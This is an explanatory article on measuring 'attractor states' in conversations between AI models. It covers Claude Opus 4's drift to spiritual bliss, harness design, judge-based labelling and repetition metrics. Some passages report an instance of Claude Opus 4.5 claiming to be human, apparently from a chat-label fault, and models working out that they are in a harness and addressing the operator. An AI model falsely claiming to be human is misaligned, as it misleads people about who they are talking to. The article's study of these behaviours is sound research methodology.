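# Measuring where conversations between AI models converge, across model families and pairings

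## What a conversational attractor is and how the question arose

A language model takes in text, from a person or another model, and produces text that follows on from it. If someone connects two models so that each answers the other, and gives them no task, they keep producing messages for as long as the software runs. Researchers who have tried this have repeatedly found that the conversations drift toward the same few outcomes, such as a recurring theme, a certain tone, or sometimes two sentences that alternate indefinitely. They call such an outcome an attractor, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Different models seem to have different attractors.

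Much of the current interest goes back to the system card that Anthropic released with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A system card is a document on how a new model behaved in testing. Section 5.5 covers what happened when staff connected two instances (running copies) of the model and left them to talk.

### The Claude Opus 4 conversations

Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, set up the conversations to learn what Claude prefers to do when nobody asks it for anything. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had expected each pair to pick a topic and chat about it.

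The opening prompts were short and open-ended, such as "You have complete freedom" or "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". Anthropic counted words in 200 such conversations of 30 turns each. The card doesn't define a turn, so each conversation may have had 30 messages or 60.

In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the two instances quickly began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then moved from philosophy to thanking each other profusely, and later to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most of the conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, rows of emoji, or messages containing little more than the word "silence" in brackets.

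The 90 to 100% figure applies only to the first step. For the last step, Anthropic says "most" without giving a percentage. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) apply "upward of 90%" to the whole path from philosophy to near-silence, which is more than the card supports.

The word counts show the same pattern. "Consciousness" occurred in all 200 transcripts, about 96 times in each on average, and "eternal" occurred in 99.5% of them. Emoji appeared less consistently. The most common one, a dizzy star, was in 65.5% of transcripts, and the folded hands were in 42.5%. The spiral emoji's average of 15 uses per transcript is also misleading, because a single transcript contains 2,725 of them, roughly nine tenths of all the spirals in the 200 conversations.

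Anthropic also ran a version in which the models could end the conversation, which they did after about 7 turns. These shorter conversations moved through discussion of consciousness and expressions of gratitude as before, but typically ended without a spiritual phase. The well-known ending therefore comes from conversations the models could not leave, and some of the silence late in those conversations may have occurred because the models had nothing more to add but could not stop.

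Transcripts of this kind had circulated online before the card came out. In *Claude Finds God*, a July 2025 interview, Fish and Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, recall seeing them and assuming that somebody had steered the models there with special prompts. Bowman tried steering the models himself, using prompts modeled on the "infinite backrooms", a collection of Claude-to-Claude conversations known for apocalyptic prophecy in the style of a computer terminal. He got almost no prophecy, and the blissful pattern kept appearing instead. Anthropic also saw the pattern in other Claude models and in some task-based tests.

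### How a small bias could compound

A harness is the software that passes messages between two models. It sends an opening prompt to model A, then passes A's reply to model B, usually as though a human user had typed it. B's reply goes back to A with the conversation so far, and the cycle repeats. Each message is one turn, so if A writes "What shall we discuss?" and B answers "Perhaps memory", two turns have passed. Self-play is a conversation between two instances of the same model, such as Claude Opus 4. Mixed-play is a conversation between different models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.

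In an ordinary chat, the user adds new material with every other message. When two models talk to each other, nothing comes from outside after the opening prompt except the randomness in how each model picks its words. If model A's first message leans slightly towards some subject, that lean becomes part of what model B responds to.

Scott Alexander built an explanation on this in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He starts with images Gene Kogan made by asking ChatGPT hundreds of times to redraw a photograph as it would look five seconds later, feeding each result back in. The final images were monstrous caricatures of Black people, with everything else in the scene gone. Asking ChatGPT simply to copy the picture each time had the same result. Alexander guesses that the image generator has a very slight bias towards adding diversity, which is too small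 to notice in one picture but accumulates with each round.

Alexander thinks two Claudes in conversation work the same way. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and a character with all those traits is, in his phrase, "kind of a hippie". Such a character has a slight tendency to bring up consciousness and bliss. If a user asks about flatworm genetics, Claude still answers about flatworm genetics, because the question sets the topic. When two Claudes respond only to each other, with no such question, the tendency adds up.

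Some invented arithmetic makes the mechanism easier to see. Give every message a score for spiritual warmth, and suppose that each message keeps 90% of the warmth of the one before it and adds 1 point of its own:

w(next) = 0.9 × w(now) + 1

A conversation that starts at 0 points of warmth rises to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and reaches about 9.6 after 30 turns, because each reply feeds into the next. Anyone who tested the model only on single cold questions would find 1 point of warmth and probably ignore it.

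Alexander calls this "just a theory", and Bowman thinks it is about right. Fish is more hesitant. He isn't surprised that two copies of a model push each other to some extreme, but he would not have guessed that this one theme would dominate all the others so thoroughly, and he stresses how uncertain the causes are. Comparing Claude models with one another doesn't settle the cause either because, as Bowman points out, they differ in their training data and in several stages of training at once.

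Compounding may well explain why the conversations drift, but it isn't enough to explain the order of their phases. Clara Collier pointed out in the same interview that if each model picks up and exaggerates what the other has just written, the exchange should get more and more manic, yet it calms down. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation fails at more than one point, because a loop that amplifies talk of consciousness should produce ever deeper philosophy, while the conversations move from philosophy to speculation to manic joy to stillness. The arithmetic above has the same gap, since it lets warmth rise and level off but never turns it into silence.

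The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, written during the research training programme MATS 9.0 with runs from February 2026, offers a different guess. Long conversations may carry a model away from the kind of text its assistant training covered, so that it falls back on the habits of a base model (one not yet trained to act as an assistant) and starts repeating itself. In a reply under the post, the author acknowledged that the states may only look like this and that something more interesting may be going on.

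Neither explanation has been established. Testing Alexander's would require measuring the lean in single replies and then checking whether it predicts where long conversations go. His essay includes the analogy with pictures but no such measurement.

### What counts as an attractor

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that the system approaches from nearby and then doesn't leave. Its basin is the set of all starting points that lead to it. For example, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, stays there, and rolls back after a nudge.

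The warmth rule has an attractor at 10, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. A conversation that starts at 50 falls to 46, then 42.4, and is down to about 11.7 after 30 turns. If something moves a settled conversation from 10 to 20, the next scores are 19 and 18.1, and the gap from 10 keeps shrinking by a tenth each turn.

If the rule is changed so that each message keeps all the warmth of the last one and adds 1, there is no attractor. From any start above zero, the score passes 30 after 30 turns and keeps rising, and the effect of a 10-point disturbance never fades. Yet under either rule, a conversation would start cool and end warm over 30 turns, and a reader of the transcripts could easily say that both had "fallen into" the same state. A reader therefore can't tell from the endings alone whether conversations are attracted to a common state or only drifting in the same direction.

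For conversations between models, the definition comes down to three tests:

1. Conversations with different starts reach the same region.
2. Once there, they stay for the rest of the run, and a longer run doesn't carry them out again.
3. After a disturbance, such as a message about tax law dropped in at turn 20, they come back.

An attractor can be a single message or a cycle of messages, such as two models trading the same pair of farewells forever.

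The third test is the hardest because a model picks its words partly at random, so two identical set-ups can diverge without any disturbance. Kaplanski (2026) measured this in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*. He fed gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, its own growing text for 30 steps and grouped the endings by similarity. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups about 35% of the time. When he inserted up to 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) into one run of a pair, the two ended in different groups at most about 67% of the time. The insertion therefore accounts for at most about 32 percentage points, and a researcher with no undisturbed pairs for comparison would have attributed about twice that to it. This is a single-author preprint about one model continuing its own text, so the 35% won't carry over to two models in conversation, but studies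 of such conversations still need undisturbed pairs for comparison.

People often use the word "attractor" after checking only the first test, and sometimes only part of it. The Claude Opus 4 result is strong evidence of repetition, since most of the 200 conversations went the same way. But the prompts quoted in the card all invite the models to do anything at all, so the range of starts is narrow. Bowman said in the interview that pairs that begin on some other topic reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the conversation and then slide into bliss, but he gave no counts. His description of very long runs bears on the second test. He said they dwindle to many empty turns and then perhaps a single candle emoji. The card reports no experiment for the third test.

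The MATS post defines attractor states by example. Its labels for the various models rest on 30-turn conversations from five opening prompts, all rewordings of "talk about whatever you like". This became a problem when a reader asked whether one conversation, in which Claude Opus 4.5 suddenly claimed to be the human facilitator, showed a real attractor or a slip that the conversation would soon have left behind had it not hit the turn limit. The author answered that it had happened only once and that there had been few repeat runs, and a single episode can't pass even the first test for an attractor.

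Ko and Geiping are more careful and write of "attractor-like" basins. Their debates start from 20 different controversial topics, and they repeated the runs three times in selected settings. They establish that each model's self-play debates end in a region of its own, which is good evidence on the first test. Their results don't show whether a debate would return to that region after a disturbance.

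### Turning text into distances

All three tests depend on being able to say that two conversations are in the same region. A person can read the transcripts and judge, but that gets slow and subjective over hundreds of runs, so researchers also turn each message into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text, produced by a model whose training places texts of similar meaning close together. Ko and Geiping use lists of 384 numbers. Two are enough for an example:

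- "Thank you, dear friend": (3, 4)
- "My gratitude is endless": (4, 3)
- "Sort the list before you search it": (4, −3)

Each list is an arrow from the origin, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows shows how nearly they point the same way. To get it, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows. Cosine distance is one minus the result:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

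All three arrows have length 5. For the two messages of thanks, the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. For the first message and the one about sorting, the products add up to 12 − 12 = 0, so the distance is 1. The distance ranges from 0 for arrows in the same direction to 2 for arrows in opposite directions. It ignores their length, so (6, 8) is at distance 0 from (3, 4).

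An endpoint is the embedding of a model's final message in a conversation. Suppose one self-play conversation opens on chess and another on volcanoes. If the embeddings of their first messages are 0.9 apart and their endpoints are 0.1 apart, the conversations have clearly come closer. Whether 0.1 is close enough to count as the same region depends on how far apart the endpoints are when the same chess conversation is run twice.

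## Setting up the conversations

A researcher has to make about ten decisions before two models can start a conversation, from what instructions to give each model to how many times to run the conversation. Any of these decisions can change where the conversation ends up. Researchers have made them very differently, which is one reason their results are hard to compare.

Anthropic's free conversations, the MATS post and the debates by Ko and Geiping each connect two models. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) connects three and lets them talk for far longer. The system prompt in the table is the standing instruction a model reads before the conversation starts.

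| | Anthropic (May 2025) | MATS post (February 2026) | Ko and Geiping (June 2026) | Kong and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models per conversation | 2, both Claude Opus 4 | 2, mostly the same model | 2, same or different | 3, mostly the same model |
| System prompt | Not stated | "You are a helpful assistant" | An online forum, plus a viewpoint to hold | A name, the others' names and "an infinite space" |
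| Opening | Invitations to do anything | 5 rewordings of one such invitation | Neutral statement on one of 20 topics | No topic or task |
| Length | 30 turns | 30 turns | 20 turns (10 for Claude Opus 4.5) | 200 or 1,000 rounds |
| Option to stop | Only in a separate version | No | No | No |
| Runs | 200 conversations | 5 per model, few repeats | 1 per topic, 3 in selected settings | 3 per model and condition |

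The studies measure conversation length in different units. Ko and Geiping compare what the two models wrote "in the same turn", so a turn seems to contain one message from each model. A 20-turn debate would then have 40 messages. In the three-model simulations, each model speaks once per round, and the other two react to anything addressed to them. A round therefore has 3 to 9 messages, and a run of 1,000 rounds has 3,000 to 9,000, not counting replies to group invitations.

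### What the models read

The system prompt can create a pattern that looks like a trait of the model. If both models are given the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the conversation has two assistants and no user. When the MATS author asked two instances of GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing, one asked about the other's climbing style, level and goals so that it could tailor its advice. The other said it doesn't climb, offered its help, and asked the same three questions back. Some of the circling in those conversations may therefore come from the prompt.

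Kong and colleagues wanted to avoid steering the models towards any topic, so their default prompt places them in a space "with no constraints or rules". That wording is hardly neutral, since a model could well take it as an invitation to be dreamy. The default prompt, as printed, also contains the typo "along or with others", while one of the variants they compared it with has "alone". This difference probably doesn't matter, but readers can judge that only because they published the exact wording.

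The opening prompt gives the models their first material to build on. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) fed existing conversations to DeepSeek-V3 and grouped the results into clusters. One cluster was "sensual / embodied", but about 20% of the input conversations bordered on the pornographic, and the cluster might not have appeared without them. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no such cluster, so the model matters too. Bricknell suggests using input conversations written by the model being tested.

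Assigned roles can also make models differ, or keep them apart. Ko and Geiping assigned one model to support a proposal and the other to oppose it, and told each in its system prompt that it "intrinsically" believes its side. They then repeated the self-play debates with both participants as neutral discussants. Different models still ended in separate regions, so the debating roles can't fully explain the separation.

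A researcher must also decide what to tell each model about its partner. Ko and Geiping's prompt calls it "the other individual" and doesn't mention AI. Leaving out the partner's identity also affects the conversation. The blog post *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* describes two Claude instances that shared a system prompt and started from "Hello there." They either argued about which was the real Claude or worked out that they were in a harness and began greeting the human operator. A reader of the MATS post reported that Claude Sonnet and Haiku models often struggle to accept that they are talking to another Claude unless the system prompt explains it. However, explaining it introduces the subject of AI before the first message, so if the models then talk about AI consciousness, the system prompt may have prompted them to.

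In mixed-play, the model that speaks first may set the topic for both, so it makes sense to run every pair in both orders. Ko and Geiping list one pair, Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5, in both orders, and Qwen has the stronger pull each time. If the names are listed in speaking order, this suggests that speaking first doesn't determine which model has the stronger pull in this pair, but their other 15 pairs appear in one order only. Kong and colleagues avoid a fixed first speaker by shuffling the order every round.

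Researchers can also easily lose track of whether the opening text counts as a turn. Ko and Geiping report how widely each model's messages spread across the 20 topics at turn 1, and six of the eight models have exactly the same value, 0.3132. Six models writing their own messages would be very unlikely to match exactly, so turn 1 for those six is most likely the shared opening text. If so, that text partly explains Ko and Geiping's observation that the models' paths start close together and then separate, although it doesn't explain the separation at the end.

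### Length, memory and randomness

The turn limit determines which part of a conversation counts as its ending. For one model in the MATS post, farewells filled 30 to 50% of the turns. Suppose a pair starts saying goodbye at turn 16 and never stops. The farewell share is 0% with a limit of 15 turns, 50% with 30, and 75% with 60, although the models behave the same way in all three cases. Comparisons between models therefore need conversations of equal length. Ko and Geiping could afford only 10 turns for Claude Opus 4.5, so its endpoints correspond to the halfway point of the other models' conversations.

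A model can respond only to what the harness gives it. In the simplest design, each model sees the whole conversation every time. That becomes impractical over thousands of messages, so Kong and colleagues show each model the most recent rounds plus older messages that the software retrieves for their relevance to the current ones. Retrieval could itself keep a conversation on the same topic, since a model discussing rivers would keep getting back its old remarks about rivers. But when the researchers ran GPT-4-mini without this long-term memory, the range of meanings did not widen.

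Measurements can also end up in the memory. After each turn, Ko and Geiping have the models rate statements about the topic while the full conversation is in context. If the questions and answers stayed in the history, they would keep steering the debate back to its topic, so anyone repeating the experiment needs to know whether the harness removes them.

The main sampling setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word). At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable next token, so repeat runs from the same prompt should be nearly identical and add almost no information. In the simulations by Kong and colleagues, runs at temperature 0 still differed because the harness gives the models new random names each time, which changes the input text. Kong and colleagues normally use a temperature of 0.9 and limit each message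 to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

The number of conversations limits what a study can conclude. If a theme occurred in only 55% of a model's conversations overall, it would still appear in all five of a five-conversation sample about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). For it to appear in all 200 of a 200-conversation sample equally often, it would have to occur in about 98.5% of conversations overall. So five conversations can reveal a strong tendency but can't distinguish "nearly always" from "a bit more than half the time".

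Kong and colleagues examined the same problem for distances. They ran five models six times each and estimated the standard error (roughly the typical size of the mistake) in the average cosine distance between runs. The standard error fell from 0.066 with three runs to 0.033 with six. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, it fell from 0.108 to 0.033. Most of their comparisons use three runs, so small differences between their conditions deserve little weight.

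### When the models can leave

When Anthropic let the models end the conversation, they usually did so after about 7 turns, before the spiritual phase. A researcher who had run only this version would have reported that Claude discusses consciousness and expresses thanks, but would usually have missed the spiritual phase.

Letting models leave also changes which conversations remain to be measured. If every message had a one-in-seven chance of ending the conversation, the average length would be 7 turns, and only about 1% of conversations, or 2 out of 200, would still be running at turn 30. Those two would also be unusual, because neither model chose to leave at any earlier point. An average over the conversations that reach turn 30 would therefore be a poor measure of how the models usually behave.

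In one MATS conversation, the models had no way to end the conversation. An instance of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that they had found "the natural end", and its partner agreed and said goodbye. After four blank messages, one of the models remarked that exchanging silence was just the loop "in its final form". The models had tried to finish, so it would be odd to interpret the blank messages as a preference for silence.

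Offering an exit shows where models choose to finish, while forcing them to continue shows what they produce when they can't leave, so neither ending is definitive. Offering an exit may also make models finish earlier, just by mentioning leaving in the prompt. One way to get both results from the same conversation is to record the turn at which a model leaves, save the conversation at that point, and continue a copy without the exit.

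### Faults in the harness

The software that runs a conversation between two models has to keep two versions of the history. In model A's version, A's messages are labeled "assistant" and B's are labeled "user". In B's version, the labels are swapped. If the software mixes up the labels, a model may treat its partner's messages as its own, and the conversation can look strange because of the labeling error rather than the model.

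The MATS runs of Claude Opus 4.5 raise two doubts of this sort. A reader noticed that the models seemed to know immediately that they were two AIs, although the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" doesn't mention this. The reader also said that the published code contains a system prompt that the author had disabled by commenting it out, and asked whether these runs had used it. The author answered the reader's other questions but not this one.

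The author also pasted one of the conversations back into the model and asked about it. The model replied that "the setup described it as a conversation between two AI instances". This fits the reader's suspicion, but it is weak evidence because, in the same reply, the model also claimed to be human. The system prompt behind the Opus 4.5 results remains uncertain.

The claim to be human may itself be a fault. It first appeared in a message that opens with "Human:", followed by a note that the conversation has finished. The reader pointed out that Anthropic's chat format seems to use this label to mark the start of a user's message. After a conversation that looked complete, the model may have continued the transcript by writing the next user message. The harness passed this on as an ordinary reply, which led to confusion about who was human. The author had not known about the label and found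 the explanation plausible. When the author insisted on a direct answer, the model said that it was Claude. A harness that flags any reply containing a speaker label would have caught the problem.

Provider errors can make conversations falsely appear to converge. Ko and Geiping couldn't describe how Qwen's self-play ended in the case they examined because the provider had returned errors in the late turns. If a harness saves an error message as a reply, every copy of that message has the same embedding, and the distance of 0 between them looks like perfect convergence. The numerical results still include endpoints for Qwen, so it would be useful to know how many are real replies.

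A cap on message length can cut a model off in the middle of a sentence, and its partner may then finish the sentence instead of answering. To guard against this, Ko and Geiping's system prompt instructs the models to respond with their own opinion if the other's thought is unfinished. The three-model harness also relies on another model, GPT-4-mini, to judge whether each message is addressed to anyone. If it misjudges a message as private, none of the other models react to it.

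### A minimal record

Another group could repeat an experiment from the following record:

- The exact identifier and provider of each model, and the dates of the runs. "Qwen 3.5" in Ko and Geiping's tables could be either of two models they list.
- Every prompt word for word. The harness should save the system prompt with each transcript so that nobody has to reconstruct it later.
- Which models saw the opening prompt, and whether it counts as a turn.
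- The roles, and anything the models could read about their partner.
- The order of speaking and, in mixed-play, the results for both orders.
- The length in messages, and why each conversation stopped (the limit, an exit or an error).
- How much of the history each model sees, how any retrieval works, and whether measurement questions enter it.
- The temperature, other sampling settings, the cap on message length and any fixed random seed.
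- The wording of any exit option, and whether one model alone can use it.
- The number of runs planned, completed and discarded, with the rule for discarding them.
- The unedited transcripts and the version of the code that produced them. Kong and colleagues archived a fixed version of theirs.

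## Labelling themes, behaviour and repetition in transcripts

A batch of 200 conversations of 30 turns contains thousands of messages, and someone has to label what happens in them before anyone can say that most of the conversations went the same way. In the interview with Bowman and Fish, Fish says he set up software to sort his Claude conversations by topic and mood after they finished, but he still spent a night reading the transcripts.

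Researchers have mostly turned transcripts into data in four ways: counting words, asking a language model to assign each conversation to a theme, asking it to score each message for traits, and grouping texts by similarity without choosing themes first. The same transcripts can give very different rates depending on the method and the exact rule used.

### Counting words and symbols

Counting words is easy and gives the same results every time someone repeats it on the same transcripts. It can also reveal themes that few people would have expected, such as dancing. In Anthropic's table for Claude Opus 4, "dance" appears in 99% of the 200 transcripts, about 60 times per transcript on average and 531 times in one of them.

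The same table includes "every", "always", "never" and "word", which are common in all sorts of text. To know whether Claude Opus 4 used them unusually often, a reader would need counts from other conversations, such as the same model's chats with people. The counts also rise with message length, so uses per 1,000 words would be better for comparing models.

Word counts ignore how a word is used. "Perfect" occurs in every transcript, but in the excerpts Anthropic printed it sometimes describes a mystical silence and sometimes is a one-word reply. If a model wrote "let's stop talking about consciousness", the count for consciousness would go up. Word counts also miss the silence late in these conversations, because an empty message has no words.

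### A judge with a fixed list of themes

A theme classifier is usually a language model, called the judge, that receives a transcript and a written rubric. The rubric names and defines each theme, for example "gratitude: most of the message thanks or praises the partner", and the judge returns one of the theme names. Unlike a keyword count, it can recognise "I bow to the awareness in you" as spiritual even if none of those words is a listed keyword.

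The judge can only assign labels that are on its list. A list written after reading Claude's conversations might contain consciousness, gratitude and bliss, and the judge would then label GPT-5.2's tendency to design technical systems as "other". A large "other" category is therefore a reason to read those transcripts and revise the list.

Letting the judge describe each conversation freely avoids this problem but makes models hard to compare. The published analysis of Grok 4.1 Fast in the MATS runs mentions escalating pornographic content, particularly in two of the five conversations. When a reader asked whether other models did this, the author thought it was mostly Grok but hadn't looked for it specifically. A fixed list of labels that included "sexual content" would have made the judge check every model for it.

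Labelling the topic and the ending separately also helps, because a judge limited to one label would have to choose between them. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of tests that Anthropic ran on several Claude models, gives both for 200 self-play conversations per model, each 30 turns long. For Claude Mythos Preview, the most common topic was uncertainty, at about 50%, and the most common ending was a "meta-loop", at 55%, in which the two instances keep discussing why they can't finish.

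### How the labelling rule changes the rate

Suppose that a model's self-play conversations all follow the same course. The first 16 turns are about consciousness, the next 8 are thanks, and the last 6 are silence. Four reasonable rules then give four different sets of results, although the judge makes no mistakes:

| Rule | Consciousness | Gratitude | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any appearance in the transcript | 100% | 100% | 100% |
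| The one theme with the most turns | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Every theme with at least a quarter of the turns | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The main theme of the last 5 turns | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Measuring where conversations converge requires the last rule, or something close to it. The "any appearance" rule is the easiest to misread, because a theme can appear in every conversation without any of them settling on it. For Claude Opus 4, the word "consciousness" occurs in 100% of the transcripts from May 2025, but consciousness is the main topic in only about 35% of those from the later tests in *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*. The opening prompts also differed, so the labelling rule may not account for the whole gap.

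Averages over a whole conversation can also hide how it ends. In Ko and Geiping's June 2026 debates, comments about the conversation itself make up an average share of 0.345 of what Claude Haiku 4.5 writes, but this rises from 0.065 in the first three turns to 0.476 in the last three. For GPT-4o mini, social filler with no argument in it averages 0.285 but rises from 0.015 to 0.506, about half of what the model writes in the last three turns.

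### Scoring traits turn by turn

Those figures come from trait scoring, in which a judge rates every message on several features instead of giving the whole conversation a single label. Ko and Geiping used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the judge and selected eight traits for their main results, including agreement, flattery, rebuttal and meta-commentary (comments about the conversation itself). Trait scores show gradual change, so they suit conversations that drift. They can also show whether a model writes differently with a different partner.

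One message can score high on several traits. In a debate on banning cell phones in schools, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked whether the two models had really tested their consensus. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered, "You've landed on a critical metacognitive insight." The reply both praises the partner and comments on the conversation, so a judge that could assign only one label would have to leave out one of these traits.

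Ko and Geiping describe the scores as running from 0 to 1, but their definitions put agreement, rationality and positive or negative sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rationality score across all models falls from 0.411 in the early turns to −0.188 in the late ones, which would be impossible on a 0 to 1 scale. The rationality score measures how far a message appeals to logic and evidence rather than feeling, so a confident argument full of false statistics could score high.

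On the wider scale, a mean near 0 is ambiguous. A model that takes a middling position every time averages 0 for agreement, and so does one that alternates between full agreement (1) and flat rejection (−1). The scores for individual messages are worth plotting before drawing conclusions from the mean.

The judge scores meta-commentary and rebuttal as shares of each message. It divides the message among eight kinds of argumentative move, and the shares add up to 1. If half of a message is social filler, the other kinds add up to only half. A fall in rebuttal may therefore only mean that the messages contain more social filler, such as thanks, even if the models argue as much as before.

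A trait's name can also mislead, since a reader who sees only the word "intensity" could easily imagine a very emotional model. Nemotron, an Nvidia model, has the highest intensity in the main results, at 0.843. Yet the judge's sentiment scores put 68% of its weight on neutral, and a separate emotion classifier, applied sentence by sentence, gives "neutral" an average probability of 0.82. The definitions describe sentiment intensity as the strength of emotional expression, but the reported trait may be "force", meaning how firmly a model commits to its claims, since Nemotron has a similar force score of 0.868 in the appendix.

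### Clustering without preset themes

Clustering groups texts by their embeddings, without categories defined in advance. The usual method is k-means. The researcher picks the number of groups, k, and the software places k centre points among the embeddings. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts' embeddings, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Someone then reads a few texts from each group and names the group.

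To produce the 2026 clusters for DeepSeek-V3, Bricknell gave the model the 1,000 longest conversations in a public collection of chats between people and language models, and asked it after each one to describe which part was "most alive right now". Bricknell embedded only these answers and reduced each embedding to 50 numbers. Four methods for estimating the number of groups all gave five, and k-means assigned each answer to one of the five groups.

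All four methods found five groups, but their agreement is limited evidence because they used the same shortened embeddings. If the shortening had pushed the answers into clumps, every method would have found those clumps. A reader of the write-up also suspected that the emotional question itself had shaped the groups, and proposed asking for the model's "current processing state" to see whether the same groups appeared.

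Bricknell also tested whether the input conversation predicts the group. A simple statistical model trained on 500 conversations predicted the groups of the other 500 with an average kappa of 0.505. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the predictions fell about halfway between the two. This could mean that DeepSeek-V3 has five attractors and the input determines which one it falls into, or that the model answers in the tone of whatever it has just read. The conversations came from people's chats, not from models talking to each other, so the clusters don't show where DeepSeek-V3's self-play would end up. Running k-means on the last messages of self-play conversations would be a more direct test.

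K-means also always returns the number of groups it is set to return, even if the texts are spread evenly. And the names and descriptions given to clusters can go beyond what the texts support. Anthropic searched 250,000 conversations with real users for signs of extreme happiness in Claude Opus 4's messages, and found 1,787. Another Claude model named and described the clusters. It described the assistant in one cluster of about 40 conversations as having "repeatedly experienced profound positive emotional reactions" while fixing software. Anthropic had searched only for expressions of happiness, and says it is unclear whether they have any connection to experience.

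### Checking the labels

To check a judge, people need to label a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the judge's answers. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is how often the judge flags transcripts that have the theme, and specificity is how often it leaves transcripts without the theme unflagged.

Suppose the judge flags 50% of a model's transcripts as spiritual, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. If the true share is p, the judge correctly flags 0.90 of p and wrongly flags 0.15 of the rest:

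0.50 = 0.90p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.75p

p = (0.50 − 0.15) / 0.75 ≈ 0.47

Suppose a judge flags 90% of the transcripts that contain a spiritual theme and 15% of those that don't. If it flags 50% of one model's transcripts, the corrected rate is (0.50 − 0.15) / 0.75, or about 47%, so the errors nearly cancel out. They don't for rarer themes, because the judge would flag 15% of transcripts even if the theme never occurred. If it flags 20% of another model's transcripts, the corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.15) / 0.75, or about 7%. The theme appears to be two and a half times as common in the first model's transcripts as in the second's before the correction, and seven times as common after it.

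The correction depends on how accurately the human sample measures the judge's errors. If the specificity of 0.85 comes from 50 transcripts, its standard error is about 0.05, so the true value could plausibly be between 0.75 and 0.95. The corrected rate for the first model then ranges from 38% to 53%, before accounting for uncertainty in the sensitivity. The judge may also make different errors on different models. It might label Claude's spiritual language correctly but also label Grok's strings of invented cosmic words as spiritual, so the human sample needs transcripts from every model in the comparison.

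A second judge is cheaper than more human labels, but raw agreement between judges can be misleadingly high. Suppose two judges each call 90 of 100 transcripts spiritual and agree on 86. If each had picked its 90 at random, they would still agree on about 82 on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is only (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Even a high kappa wouldn't prove that the judges are right, since both might label every "Namaste" as spiritual when the models are just saying goodbye.

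Judges from the same model family are especially likely to share such habits, and a judge may also be lenient towards writing that resembles its own. Ko and Geiping report no human-labelled sample and no second judge, and two of the models they tested, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, come from the same company as the judge, GPT-OSS-20B. The large differences are probably still real. Claude Haiku 4.5 has nearly three times as much meta-commentary as any other model, and judge error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the flattery scores of GPT-4o mini (0.516) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.518) are so close that slight leniency towards OpenAI models could reverse their order.

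Hiding the models' names from the judge also makes sense, because a judge trained on text about Claude's "spiritual bliss" may be more likely to report it in a transcript marked "Claude". Replacing the speaker labels with A and B leaves in any names the models give when they introduce themselves, so those need to be removed too. The judge may still recognise a model by its style. Human labellers should work from the same masked transcripts.

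### Measuring repetition separately

Repetition needs its own measure because a theme label doesn't show whether a conversation is stuck in a loop. Two models can settle on a theme without looping, for example by thanking each other for 20 turns in new words every time. They can also loop by alternating between the same two sentences about tax law.

Ko and Geiping compare consecutive messages with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. It ranges from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical texts. In their debates, the score levels off at about 0.67 to 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, which reuse a lot of wording. For Grok and Claude, it only rises from about 0.13 to 0.2. ROUGE-L can't detect repeated meaning when the wording differs, so "Thank you, dear friend" and "My gratitude is endless" score 0.

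They also measure word entropy, which is low when a message uses few different words. Entropy falls over the debates, but short messages have low entropy even if they repeat nothing. A message of eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits, and one of two different words has 1 bit. When models' messages shrink to a couple of words, such as "Stillness shared", entropy alone doesn't show whether the models are repeating themselves or just writing less.

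Another way to measure repetition is to compress the whole transcript. Compression software replaces repeated text with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so a repetitive file shrinks more. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size. One reader of the MATS post used the compression program Brotli to calculate this ratio for the published conversation files. Arcee AI's Trinity Large had the highest ratio, about 57, and GPT-5.2 had about 11. This is consistent with the transcripts, where Trinity Large repeated itself word for word much more than GPT-5.2 did.

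Compression detects verbatim loops well but reworded ones badly. Some conversations between OLMo models, a family of open models, end in farewells that use different words every turn but keep the same structure and sentiment. A person sees the loop straight away, but the compressor treats most of the text as new. Embeddings or a judge with a "farewell" label would do better.

The compression ratio changes with the length of the transcript, even when the models' behaviour stays the same. Suppose new text compresses to a third of its size and exact repeats add almost nothing to the compressed size. If two models alternate between two messages of 1,000 characters each, they produce 30,000 characters in 30 turns, which compress to about 667, a ratio of 45. After 60 turns the ratio is 90.

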